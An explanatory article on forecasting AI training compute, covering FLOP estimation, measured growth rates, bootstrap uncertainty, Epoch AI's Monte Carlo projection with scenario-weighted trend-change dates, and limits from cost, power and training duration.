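# Forecasting AI compute by Monte Carlo simulation of uncertain growth rates and trend-change dates

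## What is being forecast, and why simulate it?

Forecasts of AI compute estimate how much computation developers will use to train future AI models. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and the total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. A common forecasting method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which the forecaster generates thousands of possible futures from randomly drawn inputs and reports how widely they vary. In 2022 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, published a projection based on 10,000 simulated futures. Its uncertain inputs were the growth rate of compute and the date when that growth slows.

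### Units and scales

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. (The lookalike FLOPS, or FLOP/s, usually means operations per second. It measures the speed of a chip, where FLOP measures the total work.)

Developers often don't publish the details needed to calculate training compute exactly, so outsiders estimate it. In 2018 OpenAI showed two ways of doing this for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model. The first is to count the arithmetic. AlexNet's training made 90 passes over 1.2 million images, and running the model on one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs. Each pair is two operations, and training takes about three times as many operations as running the model, so the total is roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The second is to multiply the hardware's speed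 by the training time. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics chips, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second, and OpenAI assumed they ran at a third of their top speed. This also gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI found that the two methods often agree well where both can be used, though it aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

An error of that size matters less than it sounds because training compute varies so much between models. Epoch AI's table of notable models lists AlexNet at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) at 3.1 × 10^23 and 2.1 × 10^25, and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) at 5.0 × 10^26. If a bar chart showed Grok 4 as one metre tall, GPT-4 would be about 4 centimetres tall, GPT-3 a little over half a millimetre, and AlexNet about a nanometre.

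Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by ten. A step is called an order of magnitude, or OOM. AlexNet and Grok 4 are nine OOMs apart. Growth by a constant percentage, which curves upward on an ordinary chart, is a straight line on this scale. The line's slope, in OOMs per year, is the growth rate.

Many papers give a doubling time instead. If compute doubles every d months, it doubles 12/d times a year, so its annual growth factor is 2^(12/d). Each doubling is 0.301 OOM. A 6-month doubling time means two doublings a year, which is fourfold growth, or 0.60 OOM. A 20-month doubling time means 0.6 doublings a year, which is about 1.5-fold growth, or 0.18 OOM. A tenfold rise takes about 20 months at the faster rate and about five and a half years at the slower one.

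### The measured trend

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the most demanding training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. An addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, which is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

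The 3.4-month figure rested on only about 15 systems, as Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) points out, and depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero. An unusually large training run makes the trend before it look steep and the trend after it look flat. By the estimates of the time, GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Epoch AI's table now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, some 200 times less than OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise implies. On the newer estimate, compute grew only about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months.

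Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covers 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They estimated that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges of 17 to 29 months for the early period, which has only 19 systems, and about 4 to 9 months for the later one. Sevilla and colleagues also separated out a group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, whose compute seemed to double only about every 10 months, though they were not confident that the distinction was real.

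In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with three times as many compute estimates. It put recent growth at four- to fivefold a year and recommended that range as the baseline for future growth. The November 5, 2026 update of its dashboard, *Trends in AI*, gives fivefold growth a year since 2020 for frontier language models, meaning those with the most training compute, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. The total increase is about 10,000-fold.

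The 6-month doubling time from 2022 describes milestone models of many kinds since 2010, while the newer figure covers only the largest language models since 2020. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that growth sped up from fourfold to fivefold a year.

| Period and models | Source | Doubling time | Growth a year | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, milestone models | Sevilla and colleagues | about 20 months | 1.5-fold | 0.18 |
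| 2012–2018, most demanding runs | OpenAI | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | 1.06 |
| 2010–2022, milestone models | Sevilla and colleagues | about 6 months | 4-fold | 0.60 |
| Since 2020, frontier language models | Epoch AI | 5.2 months | 5-fold | 0.70 |

### Who uses the forecasts

Researchers forecast compute per model mostly because of its link to capability. OpenAI chose this measure over chip speed or data centre size because it thought compute per model was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Researchers who want to know when AI might reach some level of ability can therefore ask when enough compute will be available. Epoch AI's 2022 projection did this by comparing its simulated futures with researcher Ajeya Cotra's earlier estimates of the compute a transformative AI system would need.

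Lawmakers also use compute as a proxy. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk", and its provider takes on further obligations. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), adds that developers must disclose a governance framework if they also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

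The legal measure of training compute differs slightly from the one researchers chart. The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, whereas Epoch AI's 2022 dataset covered only the final training run. A model could in principle exceed 10^25 FLOP under the legal definition even if a database lists it below that level.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly when compute grows this fast. At fivefold growth a year, frontier compute rises from the European threshold to the Californian one in about 17 months. In Epoch AI's table it took 23 months, from GPT-4 in March 2023, the first model above 10^25 FLOP, to xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, the first above 10^26. Smaller developers follow, and a rule that once applied to one or two models comes to apply to dozens. A regulator who underestimates that number may hire too few staff or burden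 more companies than intended, which is why Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and Epoch AI have forecast how many models will pass each threshold. The AI Act instructs the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, but deciding when to do so still requires some expectation of how compute will grow.

### Why one line is not enough

The simplest forecast extends the fitted line, which can work well over a few years. In 2024, Epoch AI extrapolated compute from GPT-3 in May 2020 to the release dates of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Fourfold growth a year gave 1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, while fivefold growth gave 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute actually used, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, fall between these forecasts.

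This test was easier than a real forecast because the data used to estimate the growth rates included the models to be predicted. According to the same analysis, a forecaster with only the data available by June 2020 would have found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold a year for frontier models, and would have had to choose between the two rates.

Small differences in growth rate also compound. Compute that grows fourfold a year increases by a factor of about 1 million in ten years, while compute that grows fivefold a year increases by a factor of about 9.8 million. Two rates that are hard to tell apart in the data therefore lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of nine. Forecasts from the ends of Epoch AI's current interval, fourfold and sixfold a year, differ by a factor of 58 after a decade. For the two rates a forecaster could have found in 2020,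 the factor is about 2,000.

Extending a trend line also assumes that growth never slows, though nobody expects compute to grow fivefold a year forever. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. Some current sources of growth look temporary. Longer training has supplied about a third of the scale-up since 2018, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027 on current trends. Chip supply is another constraint. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, far more slowly than the compute in the largest training runs. Leading developers have been able to grow faster than the world's supply because they started with a small share of it, and Epoch AI expects that their growth could slow once that share is much larger.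 The date of any slowdown is uncertain because developers might respond by training on more chips at once, or chip production might accelerate.

The date of a trend change matters a great deal, however. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year for five years and then returns to the old 20-month doubling time. After ten years it has risen about 8,200-fold, whereas uninterrupted fourfold growth would have raised it about a millionfold, or 128 times as much. In this example, missing the slowdown causes a far larger error than confusing fourfold with fivefold growth.

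### What a Monte Carlo simulation does

The growth rate of AI compute and the date when fast growth ends are both uncertain, and their effects interact. A high growth rate makes little difference if fast growth ends soon. A forecaster therefore needs more than the low and high lines that would be enough if only the growth rate were unknown. Monte Carlo simulation handles this by repeatedly drawing a growth rate and an end date at random and calculating the compute that results.

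The forecaster first gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, which states the values it could take and how likely each one is. A computer then draws one value at random for each input and calculates the resulting path, which is the course of compute over time. It stores the path and repeats the process thousands of times with new draws. Likely values appear in more of the paths than unlikely ones.

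Five invented draws show how the simulation works. In each, compute grows at the drawn rate until the drawn year, then doubles every 20 months.

| Path | Fast growth a year | Years of fast growth | Total growth after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0-fold | 3 | 3.1 OOM |
| B | 4.6-fold | 8 | 5.7 OOM |
| C | 5.0-fold | 5 | 4.4 OOM |
| D | 5.5-fold | 2 | 2.9 OOM |
| E | 6.0-fold | 10 | 7.8 OOM |

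Path D has the second-highest growth rate of the five and still finishes last, because its fast growth stops after two years.

To summarise the paths, the forecaster sorts the results by size and reads off quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the results falls. The 50 percent quantile is the median, which here is path C's 4.4 OOM, or about 25,000-fold growth, with two results below it and two above. Five paths are too few to estimate the extremes, but with 10,000 the forecaster can find the values that 5 percent and 95 percent of the results fall below. The range between those values is a 90 percent band. Repeating this for every year of the forecast produces the shaded region that usually surrounds the median on a published chart.

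The width of the band depends on the distributions the forecaster chose, and more repetitions won't correct a poor choice. Past data can supply the distribution for the growth rate. One technique is the bootstrap, which refits the trend to many random resamples of the data to see how much the estimate varies. The end of the current fast growth hasn't been observed yet, so a distribution for its date has to rely much more on argument and judgement.

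## How is the uncertainty in the growth rate estimated?

The growth rates in a simulation come from a line fitted to past training runs. The slope of the line is the central estimate, and bootstrapping gives the spread around it.

### Fitting the line

An ordinary linear regression can fit the trend once the forecaster has taken the logarithm of each model's compute. For models since 2010, Epoch AI's 2022 projection used the equation

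log C(t) = β + g·t

Here C(t) is the training compute of a model published at date t, β sets the height of the line, and the slope g is the growth rate. With base-10 logarithms, g is in OOMs per year and 10^g is the annual growth factor. The fitted β and g minimise the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the models and the line. The gaps are in logs, so a model with ten times the compute predicted by the line adds the same amount to the sum at 10^17 FLOP as at 10^25 FLOP.

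If y is the log of a model's compute, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages of t and y, the slope is

g = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Because of the factor (t − t̄), a model affects the slope more the further its date is from the average date. An extreme model can tilt the line a lot if it is near either end of the period, but barely tilts it if it is in the middle.

Five record-setting language models from Epoch AI's table serve as an example: GPT-3 (May 2020), Google's PaLM (April 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023), Gemini Ultra (December 2023) and Grok 3 (February 2025). Their compute ranges from 3.1 × 10^23 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the fitted slope is 0.658 OOM a year, or about 4.5-fold annual growth.

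### Resampling the models

The list of models is one of many that could have arisen, and the bootstrap estimates how much the slope would vary among such lists. A computer picks models from the list at random, returning each one before the next pick, until the new list is as long as the old one. Some models can therefore appear more than once and others not at all. The computer then refits the line to the new list and records the slope. In the example, a list with PaLM twice and GPT-3 missing gives 5.6-fold growth a year, while a list with GPT-3 and PaLM twice each, plus Grok 3, gives 4.4-fold. After a thousand or so refits, the 5 and 95 percent quantiles of the slopes are the ends of a 90 percent interval.

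Sevilla and colleagues used 1,000 resamples in their 2022 study. In each one, they multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, because different methods of estimating the same model's compute had given results that differed by about that much. For the projection, Epoch AI resampled the models from before and after 2010 separately, so each simulated path had its own fixed slow and fast rates.

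The interval is wider when the models scatter more around the line, and narrower when there are more models or they cover a longer period. In Epoch AI's 2024 re-analysis, the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Using only the models since February 2022, the estimate is 4.4-fold, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. The shorter period is about a sixth as long, and its interval is more than nine times as wide on the log scale. Over ten years of uninterrupted growth, forecasts from the two ends of the interval differ by about 0.9 OOM for the long period and 9 OOM for the short one.

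Year-to-year comparisons are even less stable. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition between states, compares the median compute of notable models in successive years. The median rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The paper attributes the jump to the rise of large language models and uses 1.35 as its growth rate. But a yearly median also changes with the mix of small and large models in the database, so neither number is a sound basis for a forecast.

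Adding models has narrowed the growth rate's confidence interval less than the increase in sample size would suggest. The 2022 estimate used 98 notable models and the 2024 estimate used 333. If the new models had been like the old ones, the interval should have shrunk by nearly half. At the same confidence level, it shrank by only about a fifth, apparently because the larger database contains a more varied set of models.

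### Where AI data break the assumptions

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty reasonably well if the data points are independent, they represent the population the forecaster cares about, and the true trend is a straight line on a log scale. AI data don't fully meet any of these conditions.

Many models share a training run. According to its methods document, *Estimation*, Epoch AI includes the compute of a pretrained base model in the total for any model built on it. Its table of notable models therefore lists PaLM and three 2022 models derived from it (Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM) at 2.5 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP each. The bootstrap treats these as four independent data points, although nearly all their compute comes from the same run. If every model in a dataset had one such duplicate, the interval would be about 30 percent too narrow. A forecaster can reduce the problem by resampling whole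 families of models instead of single ones. Shared conditions are harder to correct for. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 might have held back the largest models, and an event like that shifts many data points in the same direction.

The sample isn't random either. Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion* guide, a model can qualify for the database as notable on training cost alone if it cost at least $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Few models in the early 2010s cost that much, so the rule mostly adds expensive recent models and probably steepens the trend. Less prominent new models can take months to enter the database, which has a similar effect at the recent end of the trend. Secrecy has the opposite effect. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models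 with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have passed that level but lacked confirmed training details. The bootstrap can't reveal any of these biases, because it only resamples models already in the database.

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence, with 90 percent bounds of 3-fold, 10-fold or 31-fold in either direction, and GPT-4 is in the least certain group. If the errors are random, they add fairly little to the scatter, because notable models typically lie nearly two OOMs from the trend line anyway. An error shared by the newest models would be worse, since it would tilt the line. Such an error is quite possible, because Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores when developers disclose little, using models with known compute as a guide. If newer developers get better scores from the same compute, this method overstates their compute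 and makes growth look too fast. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency.

In its 2024 re-analysis, Epoch AI tested the straight line, a single exponential, against a trend that changes slope, a trend that also jumps, and a curve that keeps accelerating. It used a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For notable models, each alternative beat the straight line in fewer than half of the resamples. For frontier models, which Epoch AI defined as those in the top ten by compute when released, the trend with a change of slope won in every resample. The resamples also give a range of dates for that past change. A single line through the frontier models since 2010 gives 5.3-fold growth, with a narrow interval of 4.9 to 5.7. But that line averages a faster period with a slower one, and Epoch AI's preferred estimate for the period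 since about 2018 is 4.2-fold.

### The choice of models

The 2024 re-analysis fitted many subsets of the same database, and the results often differ by more than their intervals allow.

| Models | Period | Growth a year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4-fold | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2-fold | 2.7 to 3.8 |
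| Frontier | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9-fold | 5.9 to 8.0 |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier, without two AlphaGo models | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Frontier, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3-fold | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 |

The two rows that end in June 2020 are the clearest case, because their intervals don't overlap. Compute then grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is between the two intervals. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the intervals describe the trend and single models scatter around it. Still, trusting either interval would have caused the larger error. Epoch AI judged that treating the whole range from about three- to sevenfold a year as possible would have given a vaguer but reasonable projection.

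The estimated growth rate also depends on how "frontier" is defined. Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as large-scale if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its time. Applied to the 2024 data, that definition gives growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010, with an interval of 3.4 to 4.0. The top-ten definition gives 5.3-fold a year for the same period, and the intervals don't overlap. The choice of ten matters much less, since any cut-off from the top five to the top twenty gives between 5.1- and 5.5-fold.

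The table's 3.3-fold row is lower than its 4.2-fold row because it includes two unusually large models, DeepMind's 2017 Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred estimate because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. A single line fitted from 2010 to 2024 rises 5.3-fold a year with or without them, since they sit near the middle of the period. But when the trend can change slope around 2018, including them raises the start of the later segment and flattens it. Over ten years, whether they are included changes a forecast by roughly a factor of ten.

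Later revisions to the compute figures largely settle the matter in favour of the 4.2-fold estimate. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues still put both programs above 10^23 FLOP, but the figures in Epoch AI's newer table are at least 150 times lower. On the newer figures neither program set a record, because Google's 2016 translation system GNMT had already used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The revision also shows that a single compute estimate can be wrong by far more than the factor of two that Sevilla and colleagues allowed for in their resampling.

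A fast trend can also reflect catching up. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year after mid-2017, but it started well below that of the largest models in other fields. Once language models reached the overall frontier around 2020, growth in the top ten slowed to about 5-fold a year. A forecaster who extended the 9.5-fold trend would have wrongly assumed that the catch-up would continue past that point.

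The right sample depends on the question. A forecast of the largest future training run requires the frontier growth rate, while a forecast of how many models will pass a threshold must also cover smaller models, so Kumar and Manning blend several growth rates for it. If the choice remains unclear, a forecaster can give each sample a weight and draw slopes from all of them, which produces a wider distribution than any one bootstrap. With the June 2020 data, though, that distribution would have had two peaks and very little probability near 4.5, so the forecaster would still have needed some judgement to fill the gap.

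### Estimates since 2024

Newer estimates for the largest language models are close to the 2024 figure of 5-fold. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fitted a line to 42 models released since 2020, each among the top five by compute when it came out. It estimated growth of 4.8-fold a year, with an interval of 4.1 to 5.6. The line accounts for 91 percent of the variation in log compute, compared with 60 percent in Epoch AI's latest fit for all notable models. Because the largest language models scatter so little around the line, 42 of them over about five years are enough for a fairly tight estimate. The November 2026 dashboard also gives a figure of 5-fold.

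The estimate for notable models has risen. With data to September 2025, Epoch AI fitted a trend to 428 models and found 4.7-fold growth a year since 2010, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2, though the headline on the same page gives 4.4. The 2024 estimate of 4.1 lies outside that interval, even though the two estimates cover mostly the same period. Faster growth since 2024 may explain part of the rise, but the sample has also changed. In 2024 a paper with more than 1,000 citations could make a model notable, and training cost wasn't a listed criterion. The current rules raise the citation threshold to 5,000 and include high training cost as a criterion. Epoch AI also calculated the newer interval from the regression's standard error instead of a bootstrap. The two methods usually give intervals of similar width in a simple fit like this one, and both assume independent data points.

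### Narrowing the slow rate

The 2022 projection also needed a rate for the period after fast growth ends, and Epoch AI estimated it from the models before 2010. The 19 early models that Sevilla and colleagues used had left a wide 95 percent interval for the doubling time, from 17.0 to 29.3 months. Epoch AI considered this too uncertain given how well established Moore's law is. It therefore replaced each resampled slow rate with the geometric mean of that rate and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time:

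slow rate = √(estimated rate × 20-month rate)

The authors openly described this as a way to "artificially increase our precision". Because the 20-month rate is a fixed number, the geometric mean halves the spread of the slow rate on a log scale. This narrows the range of doubling times from Sevilla and colleagues from 17.0–29.3 months to 18.4–24.2 months. Thirty years of growth would add 3.7 to 6.4 OOM of compute with the original range and 4.5 to 5.9 OOM with the narrowed one, so this part of the uncertainty shrinks from 2.7 OOM to 1.4. The early years of the projection hardly change because the slow rate has little influence until fast growth fades.

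In effect, Epoch AI combined the data with a prior and gave the two equal weight. That is reasonable with 19 data points, but a prior normally has some uncertainty of its own, and this one has none. Moore's law also describes transistors, whereas training compute depends on budgets and chip prices too. Still, on Epoch AI's dashboard, AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years (about 20 months) since 2023, so a developer with a constant budget would see compute grow at almost exactly the assumed rate.

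The projection's own assumptions about future prices fit the narrowed range less well. To set the trend-change date, Epoch AI gave 75 percent weight to a scenario in which the cost of computation takes 12 years to fall tenfold. With a constant budget, compute would then double only about every 43 months and grow by 2.5 orders of magnitude in thirty years, well below the 4.5 at the bottom of the narrowed range.

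## How is the date of the trend change given a probability distribution?

Epoch AI had no data on when the current fast growth would end, so it based the trend-change date in its 2022 projection on the argument that training costs can't outgrow the economy forever. Fast growth therefore has to end by the time nobody can pay for the next training run.

### How long the money lasts

Shortly after OpenAI reported its 3.4-month doubling time, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long anyone could afford to keep up with that trend. The calculation is

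years left = log₁₀(largest affordable cost ÷ today's cost) ÷ yearly growth of cost in OOMs

Cost grows more slowly than compute because the price of computation keeps falling. The growth rate of cost is the growth rate of compute minus the yearly fall in price, with both in OOMs.

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. For the spending ceiling, Carey chose $200 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP, roughly the share the country spent on the Manhattan Project. That ceiling is 4.30 orders of magnitude above the cost of AlphaGo Zero. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, so the US government could sustain the trend for about 5 to 6 years.

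In the footnotes, Carey makes a small error by subtracting the fall in price from 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow tenfold, instead of from 1.03, the number of orders of magnitude it grew each year. The corrected range is 4.5 to 5.5 years.

Carey estimated that private companies would reach their spending limit sooner, in 3.5 to 4.5 years, assuming a limit of $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. Specialised chips that made computation 1,000 times cheaper than the normal trend would add 3 to 4 years. Carey's full range was therefore 3.5 to 10 years. These were upper bounds, since growth could stop earlier if AI research proved less useful than expected.

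Because the calculation uses logarithms, large errors in the dollar amounts have little effect on the date. If AlphaGo Zero had cost $30 million instead of $10 million, the trend would have ended only about half a year earlier.

Lohn and Musser (2022) gave a similar warning in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They calculated that if OpenAI's trend had continued at the cloud prices of the time, the largest training run would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. The June 2026 date moved only five months later if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and eleven months later if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years and suspected that it already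 had.

They were right about that trend. It implied a training run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2021, and GPT-4 used only about a quarter of that more than a year later. But growth continued at four- to fivefold a year instead of falling back to Moore's law. The affordability argument implies a limit on how long a particular growth rate can last, but not what rate follows it, so a forecaster who uses it to date a return to the old 20-month doubling time is making a further assumption.

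### Epoch AI's three scenarios

In 2022, Epoch AI repeated Carey's analysis using its own, slower growth rate of one doubling every six months. Its three scenarios differ in how fast computation gets cheaper and how much specialised chips help. Fast growth lasts about 8 more years in the "bearish" scenario, about 12 in the "middle of the road" scenario and about 18 in the "bullish" one. The calculations in this table are reconstructed using Carey's starting cost and ceiling, which reproduce all three figures.

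| Scenario | Years for the price of computation to fall tenfold | Calculation | Years of fast growth | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 | 4.30 ÷ (0.602 − 0.083) | 8.3 | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 | 4.30 ÷ (0.602 − 0.143) + 3 | 12.4 | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 | 4.30 ÷ (0.602 − 0.25) + 6 | 18.2 | 0.05 |

Fourfold growth is 0.602 OOM a year, and the number subtracted from it is the yearly fall in price. Epoch AI adds the extra 3 and 6 years to allow for specialised hardware. These additions are equivalent to assuming that chips make computation about 24 and 130 times cheaper than the normal trend would, so even the bullish scenario assumes a much smaller gain from hardware than Carey's factor of 1,000.

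These periods are longer than Carey's mainly because compute grows more slowly. In the bearish scenario, costs rise by 0.52 OOM a year. At Carey's growth rate, with the same fall in prices, they would rise by 0.95 OOM a year. The same budget therefore lasts 8.3 years instead of 4.5.

Epoch AI gave each scenario a distribution of possible dates and combined the three distributions using the weights in the table. A computer can draw a date from this mixture by picking a scenario with those probabilities, then picking a date from that scenario's distribution. The projection then blends the fast and slow rates gradually around the date. If each distribution is centred on its scenario's figure, the average is 9.3 years, or about 2031.

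The authors call the weights their best guesses, and they published a notebook in which readers can enter different ones. Equal weights would raise the average to 12.7 years. The weights matter most for the latest dates, which come almost entirely from the bullish scenario, so tripling that scenario's weight to 15 percent would make those dates about three times as common.

If the reconstruction is right, all three scenarios have the same ceiling, which is also very uncertain. With bearish prices, Carey's private-sector ceiling of $20 billion would shorten the period of fast growth from 8.3 to 6.4 years, and a ceiling of $1 trillion would lengthen it to 9.6 years.

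Epoch AI also draws the date independently of the growth rate, even though faster growth reaches the spending ceiling sooner. With bearish prices, threefold annual growth could last 10.9 years and fivefold growth only 7.0. Fivefold growth for the middle scenario's 12.4 years would end with a training run costing about $3 trillion, or 16 times the ceiling. Independent draws therefore include some paths that the affordability argument rules out, which spreads the results more widely than the argument justifies.

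### Estimating a date from past breaks

Past trend changes could in principle replace some of this guesswork, but their dates are hard to estimate even in hindsight. In its 2024 re-analysis, Epoch AI fitted two joined line segments to the frontier models, chose the break date with the best score, and repeated the search on 1,000 bootstrap resamples. Without the two AlphaGo programs, the best date for the slowdown was January 2018, about six years before the analysis, and the 80 percent interval spanned nearly three years, from October 2016 to August 2019.

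The range also depends on the form of the model. If compute can jump at the break as well as change slope, the range becomes September 2014 to June 2020. Including the AlphaGo programs narrows the range for the simpler model to December 2016 to January 2018, but this precision comes from the two outliers whose compute figures Epoch AI later cut. For the largest language models, the best estimate is June 2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021.

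Knowing the exact dates of past trend changes would not be enough to predict the next one. Growth sped up around 2010 and slowed around 2018, and two events are too few to show how long fast growth usually lasts, though some forecasting models do use past changes to allow for repeated ones in the future. Frontier compute still grew about fourfold a year after the 2018 slowdown, so that slowdown is weak evidence about when growth will return to Moore's law.

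Fitting a trend break to past data also identifies a new slowdown only after a delay. Epoch AI required at least ten models in each segment, so its method couldn't have detected a change that appeared only in the latest few models.

### Simulating when two trends meet

In its study of the longest training runs, Epoch AI instead estimated how long a training run can usefully be, projected the trend in actual training times, and simulated when the two would meet.

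The limit exists because a longer run gets more computing time, but a developer who wants a model by a certain date must start it earlier, with older chips and algorithms. In the simplest version of this trade-off, a run of L years has value proportional to L × e^(−rL), where r is the combined rate of progress in chips and algorithms, and the value is highest at L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. These rates give r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's median for the longest worthwhile run (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months).

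Frontier training runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI repeatedly drew one training-time trend and one maximum length from their bootstrap distributions and calculated when the trend would reach the maximum. The median date was May 2027, and 90 percent of the dates fell between August 2025 and September 2029.

This method does not require guessing scenario weights, because the spread of dates comes from uncertainty in the measured inputs. The result still depends heavily on the assumed limit. In another version of the analysis, Epoch AI fixed the limit at one year and put the date around 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036.

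The simulation also assumes that training times keep growing until they reach the limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, mentions accounts that frontier training runs have settled at around two months. If those accounts are right, training times stopped growing well before the economic limit. Compute could still grow quickly after training times reach the limit. If total compute grows fivefold a year and longer training supplies a factor of 1.4, the other factors together supply about 3.6-fold growth a year.

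A forecaster could simulate the affordability date in the same way. In each repetition, the simulation would draw a growth rate, a rate at which computation gets cheaper and a spending ceiling, then record when the cost reached the ceiling. Paths with faster growth would automatically get earlier dates, which would remove the problem with independent draws.

### When growth might slow

Most recent estimates put the slowdown between 2027 and the early 2030s, but they disagree about its cause. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that four physical limits would allow by 2030. The last column of this table shows when training compute would reach each range if it grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025.

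| Limit | Largest training run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | When fivefold growth reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Power, spread across US data centres | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2028 to 2033 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 2030 to 2033 |

Latency is the delay between successive steps of training that more chips can't remove. The years are only a rough guide because the ranges describe supplies in 2030. If growth reaches a limit before then, it would do so somewhat sooner than the year given, since supplies will still be smaller. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power was the constraint most likely to apply first.

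In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expected training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year until 2030 and reach about 10^29 FLOP. It thought that public human-written text might run out but that images, video and AI-generated data could replace it. Developers could get around local power shortages by training across several data centres.

Epoch AI saw investment as the biggest uncertainty, because a cluster for such a model would cost about $200 billion. It argued that existing spending plans supported the trend until at least 2028. In *The AI infrastructure paradox*, Forss (2026) is more sceptical of such plans and considers announced demand weak evidence of lasting investment.

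In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) updates the affordability argument and expects funding to fall behind rising costs between 2027 and 2029. A training system planned for 2026 costs roughly $25 billion to build, and costs are rising 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a 2028 system would cost about $140 billion, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and a 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which would require AI to have become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. A commenter objected that chip production would keep expanding and estimated that compute would grow 1.56-fold a year.

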